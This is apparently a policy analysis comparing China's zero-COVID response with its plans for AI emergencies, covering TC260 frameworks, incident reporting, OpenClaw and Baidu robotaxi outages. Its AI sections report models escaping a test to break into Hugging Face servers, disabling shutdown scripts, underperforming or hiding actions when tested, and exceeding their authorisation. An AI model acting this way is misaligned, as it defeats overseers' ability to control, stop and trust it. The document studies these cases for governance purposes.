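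New Zealand and Hong Kong make the most useful comparison. Few people in either place had caught the virus before Omicron arrived, and infections then rose steeply in both. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) found that unvaccinated people aged 60 or over in Hong Kong died at 21 times the rate of those with at least two doses. Hong Kong is far more crowded than New Zealand, and the study could not adjust for other illnesses, but vaccination probably explains most of the gap in death rates between the two places.

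Hong Kong's neglect of older people also weakens the case that bottom-line thinking caused the same neglect on the mainland. Smith and colleagues suggest that two years of successful containment had made people complacent. According to *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*, Singapore treated containment as a temporary measure until vulnerable people were vaccinated, while Hong Kong planned to continue it regardless of vaccine uptake. Most older people in Singapore had been vaccinated by early 2022, VICE reported. A government that sets no end date for its controls gives people little reason to hurry to get vaccinated, whether or not it follows a doctrine about worst cases.

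Taiwan, a democracy, made a milder version of the same mistake. Premier Su Tseng-chang promised not to lock down cities "as cruelly as China" and said, "We have a plan, and there is a rhythm to it" (Taipei Times, 2022). But *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) argues that the government lacked a clear plan for the transition and that a sudden rise in cases overwhelmed the health system. Taiwan News counted about 8,000 deaths in three months. At the end of 2022, Taiwan had recorded 658 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with 615 in South Korea and 450 in Japan.

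But people in Taiwan could publicly debate the policy's aim. In April 2022, while Shanghai was under lockdown, the former health chief Twu Shiing-jer wrote in the Taipei Times that the government should try to prevent deaths instead of infections. He proposed sending health workers to the homes of 1.6 million older people, at NT$300 a visit, or about US$16 million in all. The minister had already announced much the same aim. Taiwan then removed its controls in stages, ending home quarantine for arrivals in October and easing its mask rules in late November.

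Four differences remain that China's system could explain. The mainland kept zero-COVID for 16 months after Singapore left it and eight months after Taiwan did. It used much harsher lockdowns than Taiwan, which never imposed a general one. Its leaders forbade officials to question the policy, then dropped it within weeks of denying that they would. Some of the delay may reflect China's size and poverty, since the other five places were small or rich, and most could close their borders easily. A large rural population with few intensive-care beds was a reason to open later, but not to open without warning.

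### Five rival causes

Each of the usual explanations for zero-COVID implies something about how the policy should have begun, lasted and ended.

| Cause | Start | Persistence | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of SARS | Fast action at the first sign | Caution while the disease still looks like SARS | Slow and careful |
| Thin hospital system | Strict suppression | Controls last until vaccines and beds improve | Opening follows preparation |
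| Concern for legitimacy | Bad news held back, then a public victory | Controls last while they win support | Opening when controls cost more support than infections would |
| Governing by campaign | Delay until the top gives an order, then a mass effort | One target crowds out the others | Everyone stops when the order changes |
| One leader's commitment | Little happens until he decides | Controls last while he backs them | Sudden |

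Memory of SARS explains Taiwan's response better than the mainland's. A Taiwanese health officer noticed reports from Wuhan on social media, and the government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, a day before the first imported case. Officials in Wuhan remembered SARS too, but after announcing the first cases they played down the outbreak for weeks. New Zealand and Australia eliminated COVID-19 without having had a SARS epidemic of their own.

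The weakness of China's hospitals explains well why zero-COVID began so strictly, and much of why it lasted. Kewalramani cites a November 2021 study in which China CDC warned that opening up could cause a "colossal outbreak" beyond what hospitals could handle. According to Mankikar, Liang Wannian was still saying in October 2022 that China needed better vaccines and treatments first. But the weakness of the hospitals does not explain the exit, because the government opened up two months later, in winter, without having fixed those shortages.

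Concern for legitimacy fits all three stages. Local leaders hid bad news before their political meetings, and the later victory over the virus was popular. In the San Diego surveys that Huang cites, the share of urban residents who preferred to live under China's political system rose from 70 percent in June 2019 to 83 percent in May 2020. Mankikar draws on the political scientist Jeremy Wallace, who argues that the Party uses simple numbers to convince people that it governs well. A death count of about 5,000, compared with more than a million in the United States, was ideal for this purpose. By November 2022, economic growth was well below target and people were protesting, so the policy had become a liability. But the explanation may fit too easily, because almost any decision can look like an attempt to stay in power.

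Governing by campaign explains how China carried out zero-COVID better than why it chose the policy. Mankikar describes a habit called "point to surface", in which Beijing tries a measure in one place and extends it if it works. Beijing has run about 630 such pilot projects since 1980, and roughly half became national policy. Similarly, officials everywhere copied Wuhan's method after it succeeded there. The same habit would explain why they all stopped testing and tracing within weeks of each other in December. But China also ran its vaccination drive as a campaign and gave billions of doses, so leaders could have directed that campaign at people over 80.

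Xi's personal stake in zero-COVID helps explain the delay in ending it in 2022. Earlier leaders had let some retired elders criticise policy, which Mankikar thinks made it easier to correct mistakes. In May 2022, however, the Party warned its retired officials to follow the leadership. Kewalramani, writing that August, called low infections and deaths a "legacy issue" for Xi and did not expect him to relax the policy just to meet a growth target. Xi gave way four months later, with the virus spreading and crowds protesting, so his commitment had a limit.

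The state of the hospitals made caution reasonable at first, and legitimacy, campaign habits and Xi's authority account for most of what followed. Kewalramani lists six factors behind the policy's persistence, and bottom-line thinking is not one of them, though some are close to it, especially the fear that mass infection would lead to unrest. Leaders with that fear might have made the same calculation even if Xi had never used the phrase.

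### Can anyone test the doctrine?

Taken literally, bottom-line thinking predicts thorough preparation. Xi told officials to prepare as fully as possible for the worst case, and to make sure the country could withstand any major risk it failed to prevent. A government that followed this advice would have had enough protective clothing in January 2020. It would also have prepared for containment to fail, with boosters for older people, stocks of medicine and more intensive-care beds. China did neither. On this reading, the doctrine fits only the long period between the first outbreak and the exit from zero-COVID, when the leadership kept strict controls because it feared what would happen without them.

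On a looser reading of the doctrine, officials identify a line that events must not cross and do whatever is needed to defend it. This reading is harder to refute, but a long epidemic has more than one worst case.

An official who compares only the worst result of each policy will keep the controls while the harm from mass infection is greater than the harm from unrest and economic failure. Vaccinating older people lowers the first harm and every month of lockdown raises the second, so at some point the second should become greater and the official should lift the controls. But Xi has given officials no way to compare the two harms, no schedule for rechecking the estimates, and no rule for deciding when a bottom line has moved. In 2022, leaders kept counting infections long after they could have switched to counting deaths, and they had no basis in the doctrine for recognizing this as a mistake.

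Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the reversal also followed it. Xi warned in 2016 that economic and social trouble could turn into political trouble and threaten the Party's rule, and by late November 2022 street protests had made that danger visible. The reply has some logic. While controls worked, keeping them risked U and lifting them risked D. Once the virus was spreading despite the controls, keeping them risked both harms, so a leader who feared the worst had good reason to lift them. But the same reasoning also called for fever medicine and a slower opening.

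The obvious objection is that the doctrine is compatible with both keeping and ending zero-COVID, so it can't predict which China would choose. In his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, Xi warned of "black swans" (shocks that nobody expects) and "grey rhinos" (obvious dangers that people ignore). Mankikar reads this as an attempt to justify COVID controls by heightening the sense of threat. Seven weeks later China dropped most of the controls, and the same warning could have justified that decision just as well.

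The doctrine does help to rank the dangers in one respect, because it puts political security first. It therefore predicts that leaders will keep a policy as long as it threatens Party rule less than the alternative does. This fits the events of 2022, but the legitimacy explanation makes the same prediction, so those events don't favor either explanation over the other.

The leadership has not published its internal estimates. If internal papers from early 2022 showed that officials had estimated both harms and set a point at which they would change policy, the doctrine would deserve more credit. Researchers could also compare reserves of supplies in fields where Xi has demanded bottom-line thinking with those in similar fields where he has not. They could check whether the phrase tends to appear before major decisions or only afterwards, as a justification.

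The public record supports the modest claim that worst-case language made strict controls easy to defend and gave officials no standard for saying they had done enough. This may well have prolonged zero-COVID, but there is no good way to estimate by how many months.

### Was the system an advantage?

Chinese leaders credited the political system as a whole. In September 2020 Xi said that China had passed an "extraordinary test of history", and in January 2021 that people could "clearly see who has done better" by comparing how different systems had handled the pandemic. Officials argue that a single ruling party can concentrate people and money on one task, and that it puts lives before business interests, while Western politicians sacrificed lives to win elections and protect profits. Parts of this argument had foreign support. Huang notes that a leading expert at the World Health Organization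 urged other countries to copy China in February 2020. When cases surged in India in 2021, the American adviser Anthony Fauci recommended a lockdown, makeshift hospitals and a central command, all of which China had used in Wuhan.

This argument has some weight even after the exit from zero-COVID, because China's death rate is still well below the American rate on the high estimate of deaths in the winter wave.

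Huang accepts the early results but disputes the conclusion. He agrees that an authoritarian state can mobilise on a scale that few democracies could match, and that the United States and India failed badly. But he argues that China's strengths and failures both arise because its officials answer to their superiors and not to the public. They therefore played down the outbreak while their superiors wanted calm, and went to extremes once their superiors wanted zero cases. He adds that the countries with the best results were mostly liberal democracies, including South Korea, Finland and New Zealand.

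Huang also argued in June 2021, before Omicron, that China would have to keep its controls until enough people were immune, but that the controls made people less willing to get vaccinated. In an August 2020 survey of nearly 20,000 people in China, more than 30 percent said they would hesitate to take a vaccine. In another survey, covering 15 countries, 32 percent of the Chinese respondents who would refuse a vaccine said they were not enough at risk, the highest share in any of the countries. Huang's argument describes the next 18 months well.

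His list of successful democracies is weaker evidence because it leaves out the many that did badly. The results in the five places compared above also do not consistently match their type of government. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, had one of the best exits, while democratic Taiwan began its exit with almost a third of its oldest people unprotected. New Zealand's record weakens the official case too. By the end of July 2022, nearly eight months after giving up zero-COVID, it had recorded about 290 deaths per million, without one-party rule or a ban on criticism.

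Huang's narrower point about accountability is better supported. Singapore told its people two months in advance that the aim would change, and Taiwan did so about a month before its cases rose sharply. In China, the officials who could have given such a warning were under orders to correct anyone who said the country was opening.

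## What China has prepared for an AI emergency

China included AI security in the national emergency plan it released in February 2025, and a standards committee has since issued a response guide for companies that run generative AI services. But no binding rule yet requires developers to test a model for the abilities most likely to cause a disaster, or to withhold any model that has them. It is also unclear who would take command of the response.

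### What the leadership has said

Xi Jinping had wanted monitoring and early warning for AI since 2018. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he also called for emergency response, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he stressed that AI must always remain under human control, Xinhuanet reported in *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

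The Chinese wording is closer to the way Xi talks about other disasters. The *People's Daily* commentary *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026) quotes him calling for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for a firm "safety bottom line" (安全底线). The quoted passage does not describe a worst case, so officials still have to work out what they are preparing for.

Xi still wanted AI to develop quickly. In the same speech, he compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and he encouraged open-source development. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, described stability without speed as stagnation and speed without stability as a gamble.

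*Qiushi* itself published a much starker warning on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), written under the name Qing Yuan, argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), which usually means a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. During such a period, Qing Yuan writes, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

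*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the passage may express only the journal's view. It is one sentence in a long article about international governance, which also covers deepfakes, export controls and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. Still, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had also warned about self-improving AI two months earlier.

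Chinese officials seem to accept the danger of AI more readily than the slowdown some Western researchers propose. Thorbecke (2026) writes in the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. This fits the *Qiushi* article, which warns of risks to human survival but doesn't call for a slowdown.

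Chinese commentary also tends to present American models as the source of the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”* (2026), another commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan described a growing view that loss of control was a real risk and blamed the break-in on weak American attention to safety. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

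Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026) that CAICT had reproduced cases in which, under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu did not name the models, and added that such incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control.

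### The plans, laws and guidelines

Only some of China's documents on AI emergencies bind the companies that build AI. The table lists the main ones.

| Document | Legal force | Whom it covers | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Binding | Governments, organisations and the public | The local government first, a higher one if the event spreads |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Directs officials, but is not a law | Governments and their departments | Governments, under the general emergency system |
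| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | The internet regulator reviews services before release |
| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, November 2025 | Binding | Network operators | The operator reports to its supervisors |
| TC260 emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Providers of generative AI services | The provider |
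| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Issued as guidelines | Developers of agents | The developer, while users keep the final decision |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Developers, service providers and users | Its principles name no commander |

The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as fields that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

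That may be right, but listing a risk is weak evidence that the government has prepared for it. Disease was on Xi's list of risks in January 2018, and two years later the country was short of protective clothing. The instruction also suits landslides better than an AI emergency, because villagers can notice cracks in a hillside and warn their neighbours but cannot see that a model in a data centre has started to copy itself.

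The Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides emergency work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then monitor for danger and give early warning, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. China has used this framework for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. Officials would therefore have procedures to follow in an AI emergency, although they wrote most of them for events with a known location.

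### What a company should do

TC260 applied the four phases to AI in its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The incidents covered include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in the model behind a popular chatbot. A company that followed the guidelines would already have a response plan. Automated tools would monitor users' inputs and the model's outputs, and flag the strange answers. Staff would then grade the incident, contain it, and afterwards assess how well the company had responded.

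This procedure is sensible for a service that runs on the company's own servers. But the ten categories come from a national standard for cybersecurity incidents, and they suit a corrupted model better than a working model that gives a user accurate help with a pathogen. In the second case, nobody has attacked the system, and the first sign of harm may appear in a hospital weeks later.

A second TC260 document, the standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets more detailed requirements for the whole life of a model, from training data to monitoring after release. It covers 31 kinds of risk and requires providers to set up ways to respond quickly. China classes it as a recommended standard, but its criteria show how to pass the safety assessment that the Interim Measures make compulsory.

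### Reporting within hours

China sets short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Under national rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident to their supervising department and the police. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the internet regulator. For the most serious incidents, the supervising department then has half an hour to alert the national authorities, and the provincial office has an hour.

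Zhang and colleagues describe longer reporting deadlines outside China. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

The comparison makes China's rules look somewhat stronger than they are, because the foreign rules cover AI and the Chinese ones cover networks. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the intrusion within hours. But a developer that found in an internal test that its model could break into hospitals would have no similar deadline under the Chinese rules, because no network had yet been harmed. A short deadline also helps only if someone recognises the event and reports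 it, which was the weak point in Wuhan.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to include language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The amendment gives regulators a legal basis for asking more of developers, but does not by itself specify which dangers they should look for.

### Agents, shutdown and loss of control

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other bodies jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's files. AsiaOne reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

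The guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. That works well for a single large decision, such as a payment, but is much harder when an agent takes thousands of small steps. Discussing the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan noted that an AI system can combine hundreds or thousands of minor operations into a route its designers never imagined. A user who approved each step might still not foresee their combined effect.

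TC260's governance frameworks show how official thinking about loss of control has changed. In the first version, from September 2024, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later, the second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

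TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of this as a present problem. The preface describes AI that has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. A separate box gives examples of unexpected behaviour from industry reports. After a user told them to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done when they recognised a test. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real systems.

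TC260 concludes from these cases that growing autonomy threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI systems. This matters because emergency response plans usually depend on someone being able to turn the system off. TC260 also warns that autonomous attacks by agents could, in severe cases, cause large cybersecurity incidents with no warning. The second phase, monitoring and early warning, would then be of little help.

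The framework's principle on emergency response is less concrete. It calls for building up laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in almost exactly the words Xi had used two months earlier. TC260 also calls for research into agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks. The references to "building up" and "research" suggest that much of the system has yet to be built. The same document calls innovation the first priority.

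Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to deal with in an emergency. TC260 notes that users can remove or bypass their safety mechanisms and that nobody can update or repair every copy. A company can suspend a dangerous chatbot within minutes, but it cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers. TC260 also sees a weakness in closed models, because outsiders cannot easily check their safeguards. Xi's encouragement of open source therefore makes an emergency harder to contain, and the framework's principles do not specify who should decide when that risk is too great.

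### Who would take command

Under the Emergency Response Law, the county government where an event happens acts first and reports upwards. If the event crosses boundaries, the government that oversees all the affected areas takes charge. This suits a flood or a factory fire. But a failing AI system might run in one province, belong to a company in another and do damage in ten more, so the State Council would probably have to take over almost at once.

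The law also sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events, and different departments handle each kind. A disease made with the help of AI would look like an ordinary outbreak at first, and health officials would lead. Officials might first treat a power failure caused by an AI agent as an industrial accident. They could be slow to recognise a common cause, or could argue over which department was responsible.

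The Cyberspace Administration has the strongest claim to lead on technical questions because it regulates public AI services and guided TC260's work on the framework. But in a real disaster, the Party leadership would almost certainly set up its own body, as it did for COVID-19 two days after it closed Wuhan. An AI emergency could develop faster than an epidemic, so a two-day delay might matter more.

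A new law could settle the question. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, AsiaOne reports. In December Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, was still calling for emergency drills, regular consultation on risks and joint supervision by several departments. His article suggests that drills for AI emergencies are at least not routine, though he was not speaking for the central government, and calls for more of what already exists are common in official commentaries.

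### Better at response than prevention

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, find that China has rules for assessing AI services before release and for reporting incidents, but few for reducing the risk of a catastrophe during research and development. They think China needs more protections like a fire-resistant building code, which makes a fire less likely, as well as ones like a fire escape, which limits the losses once a building is burning.

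To pass the compulsory assessment under the Interim Measures, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A model could meet all these requirements and still be able to help an amateur build a weapon. CAICT has examined one such danger on its own initiative. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often a non-expert could get complete attack code from them.

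The assessment can also come too late. It applies to services for the public, but one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. A Chinese developer could cause a similar accident while testing a model it had never submitted for review.

Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model crosses one. Writing the policy is part of the prevention phase of the four-phase framework, and repeating the tests at fixed intervals is part of monitoring.

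China already has a voluntary framework for this, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets yellow and red lines for AI models. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework suggests measuring this with standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

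Industry promises are looser. Seventeen leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test models before release and while they are in use, and the later version mentions misuse in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how close the models came to any risk threshold.

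Other governments have gone only a little further. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. The European code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they meet the underlying legal duties. The code also calls for developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, so that they plan for it before a model reaches it.

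Frontier safety policies would not have been enough to prevent the accident that alarmed *Qiushi*'s commentators. OpenAI had such a policy in July 2026, but its models escaped during the kind of test that these policies recommend. According to Zhong Yan, the researchers had relaxed the safeguards to find the limits of the models' abilities. Such tests can be dangerous and need physical and technical isolation. Hu argued in 新华每日电讯 that instructing a model not to go online is no substitute for cutting the network connection. Hu also acknowledged that China still needed to improve its methods for evaluating models during development, testing high-risk autonomy and monitoring models after release.

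A developer that writes its own thresholds has a commercial reason to set them high. The proposal still seems worthwhile to me, because a written threshold gives officials a reason to act before anyone is harmed. The leadership never published such a threshold for changing course on zero-COVID. With one for AI, a regulator could at least ask a developer why a model had crossed it and why work was continuing.

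China's measures for responding to an AI emergency are more developed than its measures for preventing one, but mainly on paper. TC260's emergency guidelines are advisory, and companies could ignore most of them without breaking the law. If regulators want both prevention and response to work, they will have to make some of this guidance mandatory.

### A line to Washington

The *Qiushi* article argues that no country can control or respond to the most serious AI risks alone. It gives an example from 2026, when flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and incompatible reporting rules delayed efforts to limit the losses.

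China and the United States took a small step towards fixing this in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, but that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel", and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

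The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly in wording. The American one refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese one refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably only branding, but neither sentence defines an incident or gives an opening date. The governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

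Trump has spoken both for and against working with China on AI. On the day China confirmed the channel, he said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was talking about cooperation on AI in general, which leaves room for an emergency line. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

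Even a basic line could help if an agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, because the victim's government might take the attack for a deliberate act. In a quick call, the other government could explain that the agent had escaped from a test and pass on technical details for stopping it. *Qiushi*, however, recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These projects may build trust, but they would give the two sides little practice in admitting that one of their own AI systems was out of control. The Chinese official on the line would also need to know about the accident, which depends on whether the developer has told anyone in government.

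## What the pandemic suggests about a Chinese response to an AI emergency

If the pandemic is a good guide, Chinese officials would be slow to admit that an AI emergency had begun, would act forcefully once the top leaders gave an order, and would find it hard to end the response. Few writers have argued this in any detail, and China's AI incidents in 2026 were too small to test it properly. An AI system could spread in hours and reach computers abroad, so some of what worked in Wuhan might not work against it.

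### Who draws lessons from COVID-19

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expect Chinese officials to hide an AI disaster and handle it badly. In CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), they cite Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused a disaster that "authoritarian crisis bungling" made worse. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that China combined a loose safety culture with "state-induced disaster amnesia", in which the state suppresses the memory of disasters to avoid public anger. She cited the doctors and journalists who raised the alarm in Wuhan, and people who had earlier warned about SARS and about HIV in donated blood.

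This describes the first weeks in Wuhan well, but it poorly describes the next two years, when the state fought the virus openly and with enormous effort. China has also learned more than the word "amnesia" implies. Its 2025 health laws protect people who report a new disease, though they would not help an engineer who reported a dangerous model.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, expects China to respond forcefully but late. She argues that the government regulates AI lightly in practice because it wants the industry to grow. It can take strong measures in a crisis, but by then the damage may be very hard to reverse. She cites COVID-19 control as an example, along with the energy crisis of 2021, the property crackdown and China's demographic crisis. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she blamed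 the delay on a rigid hierarchy in which information is often passed on poorly.

Her account fits January 2020 and the unprepared exit of December 2022, but it fits the spring of 2020 less well, because the leaders acted late and still ended the epidemic. China has also moved early on some AI risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued in China Daily that a "small, fast and targeted" approach lets the rules keep pace with the technology.

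Other writers stress how quickly the state can halt an industry. A history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment describes the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when regulators suspended the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and crushed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. It places zero-COVID in the same pattern of assertive intervention, but also argues that leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to pursue growth when they feel behind. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, with the economy weak and people protesting against lockdowns, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI.

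The Chinese government can therefore halt an industry, but its willingness to do so varies over time. *'Not a crackdown'* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 regulators were again increasing their scrutiny of technology companies while signalling that this was not a repeat of the 2021 crackdown.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, imagines how Beijing would react if a Chinese company built a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. In the first of its three scenarios, the company publishes the model's weights and officials accept the consequences. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get access first and the public much later. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself. Four of the newsletter's writers gave their odds:

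| Writer | Open release | Access in stages | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Specialists in Chinese AI policy disagree even about whether Beijing would intervene at all before a release. They mention COVID-19 only once, as an example of the sacrifices the Party has been willing to accept.

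Drexel, Kelley and Angela Zhang argue from COVID-19 to AI, but they list the pandemic as one of several Chinese crises. None of them follows the pandemic response stage by stage and asks what would recur in an AI emergency. The predictions in the hypothetical case below are inferences from the pandemic record, not forecasts by any of them.

### The OpenClaw craze

OpenClaw is an AI agent, written by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, that handles email, calendars and travel check-ins. It needs broad access to a user's files and can communicate with the outside world, so a careless installation can expose a computer to attack. In early 2026 it became a craze in China, where people called using it "raising lobsters", after its mascot. Gordon (2026) reported in *‘Raise a lobster’* that people queued to have it installed on their laptops.

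A state cybersecurity team warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw on 5 February, according to NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown*. About five weeks later, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The industry ministry's vulnerability database published safety instructions, such as using only the latest official version and granting as few permissions as possible.

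Some local governments, however, were enthusiastic about OpenClaw, according to MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was drafting subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. In the same report, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology with extraordinary speed, but that people were adopting agents even faster.

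The episode tested ordinary regulation more than crisis management. The software was foreign, its weaknesses were public knowledge and no disaster had happened, so nobody in China had much to hide. One practical problem was that some state bodies had to ask their own staff where the software was running. Longgang's subsidies are also reminiscent of early 2020, when most local leaders were reluctant to impose lockdowns.

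### Robotaxis in Wuhan

Wuhan has had two disputes over driverless taxis run by Baidu, the Chinese search company. The first was about jobs. In late June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods. A couple of weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. The argument became a top subject on Chinese social media.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently said this outcry had changed official thinking. He also asked about a dozen such people to rank seven AI risks. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a weak job market may explain much of the change. Still, the story suggests that an AI risk gets official attention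 when it makes people angry, even if the accident itself is minor. A more dangerous fault might take longer to get top leaders' attention if it angered nobody.

The second dispute began on the evening of 31 March 2026, when roughly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled on Wuhan's roads. Fortune (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. According to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger said that the emergency button kept cutting off and that the company answered only after more than 20 calls.

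Baidu's service in Wuhan shut down the next day. Within a month, regulators had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, so no company could add cars, start new trials or enter another city. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that this was at least the second pause to follow an incident at Baidu. Unnamed sources revealed the freeze, and three ministries did not immediately answer questions. But two of Baidu's main rivals kept their existing cars on the road, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

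This reaction was more measured than that of most cities in 2022. Regulators closed the failing service in one city, froze expansion elsewhere and left the rest of the industry alone. Their decision was also easier than the one leaders faced in 2020, because a stalled car, unlike an infected person, cannot pass the problem on to others, and no one had died.

### An agent that spreads

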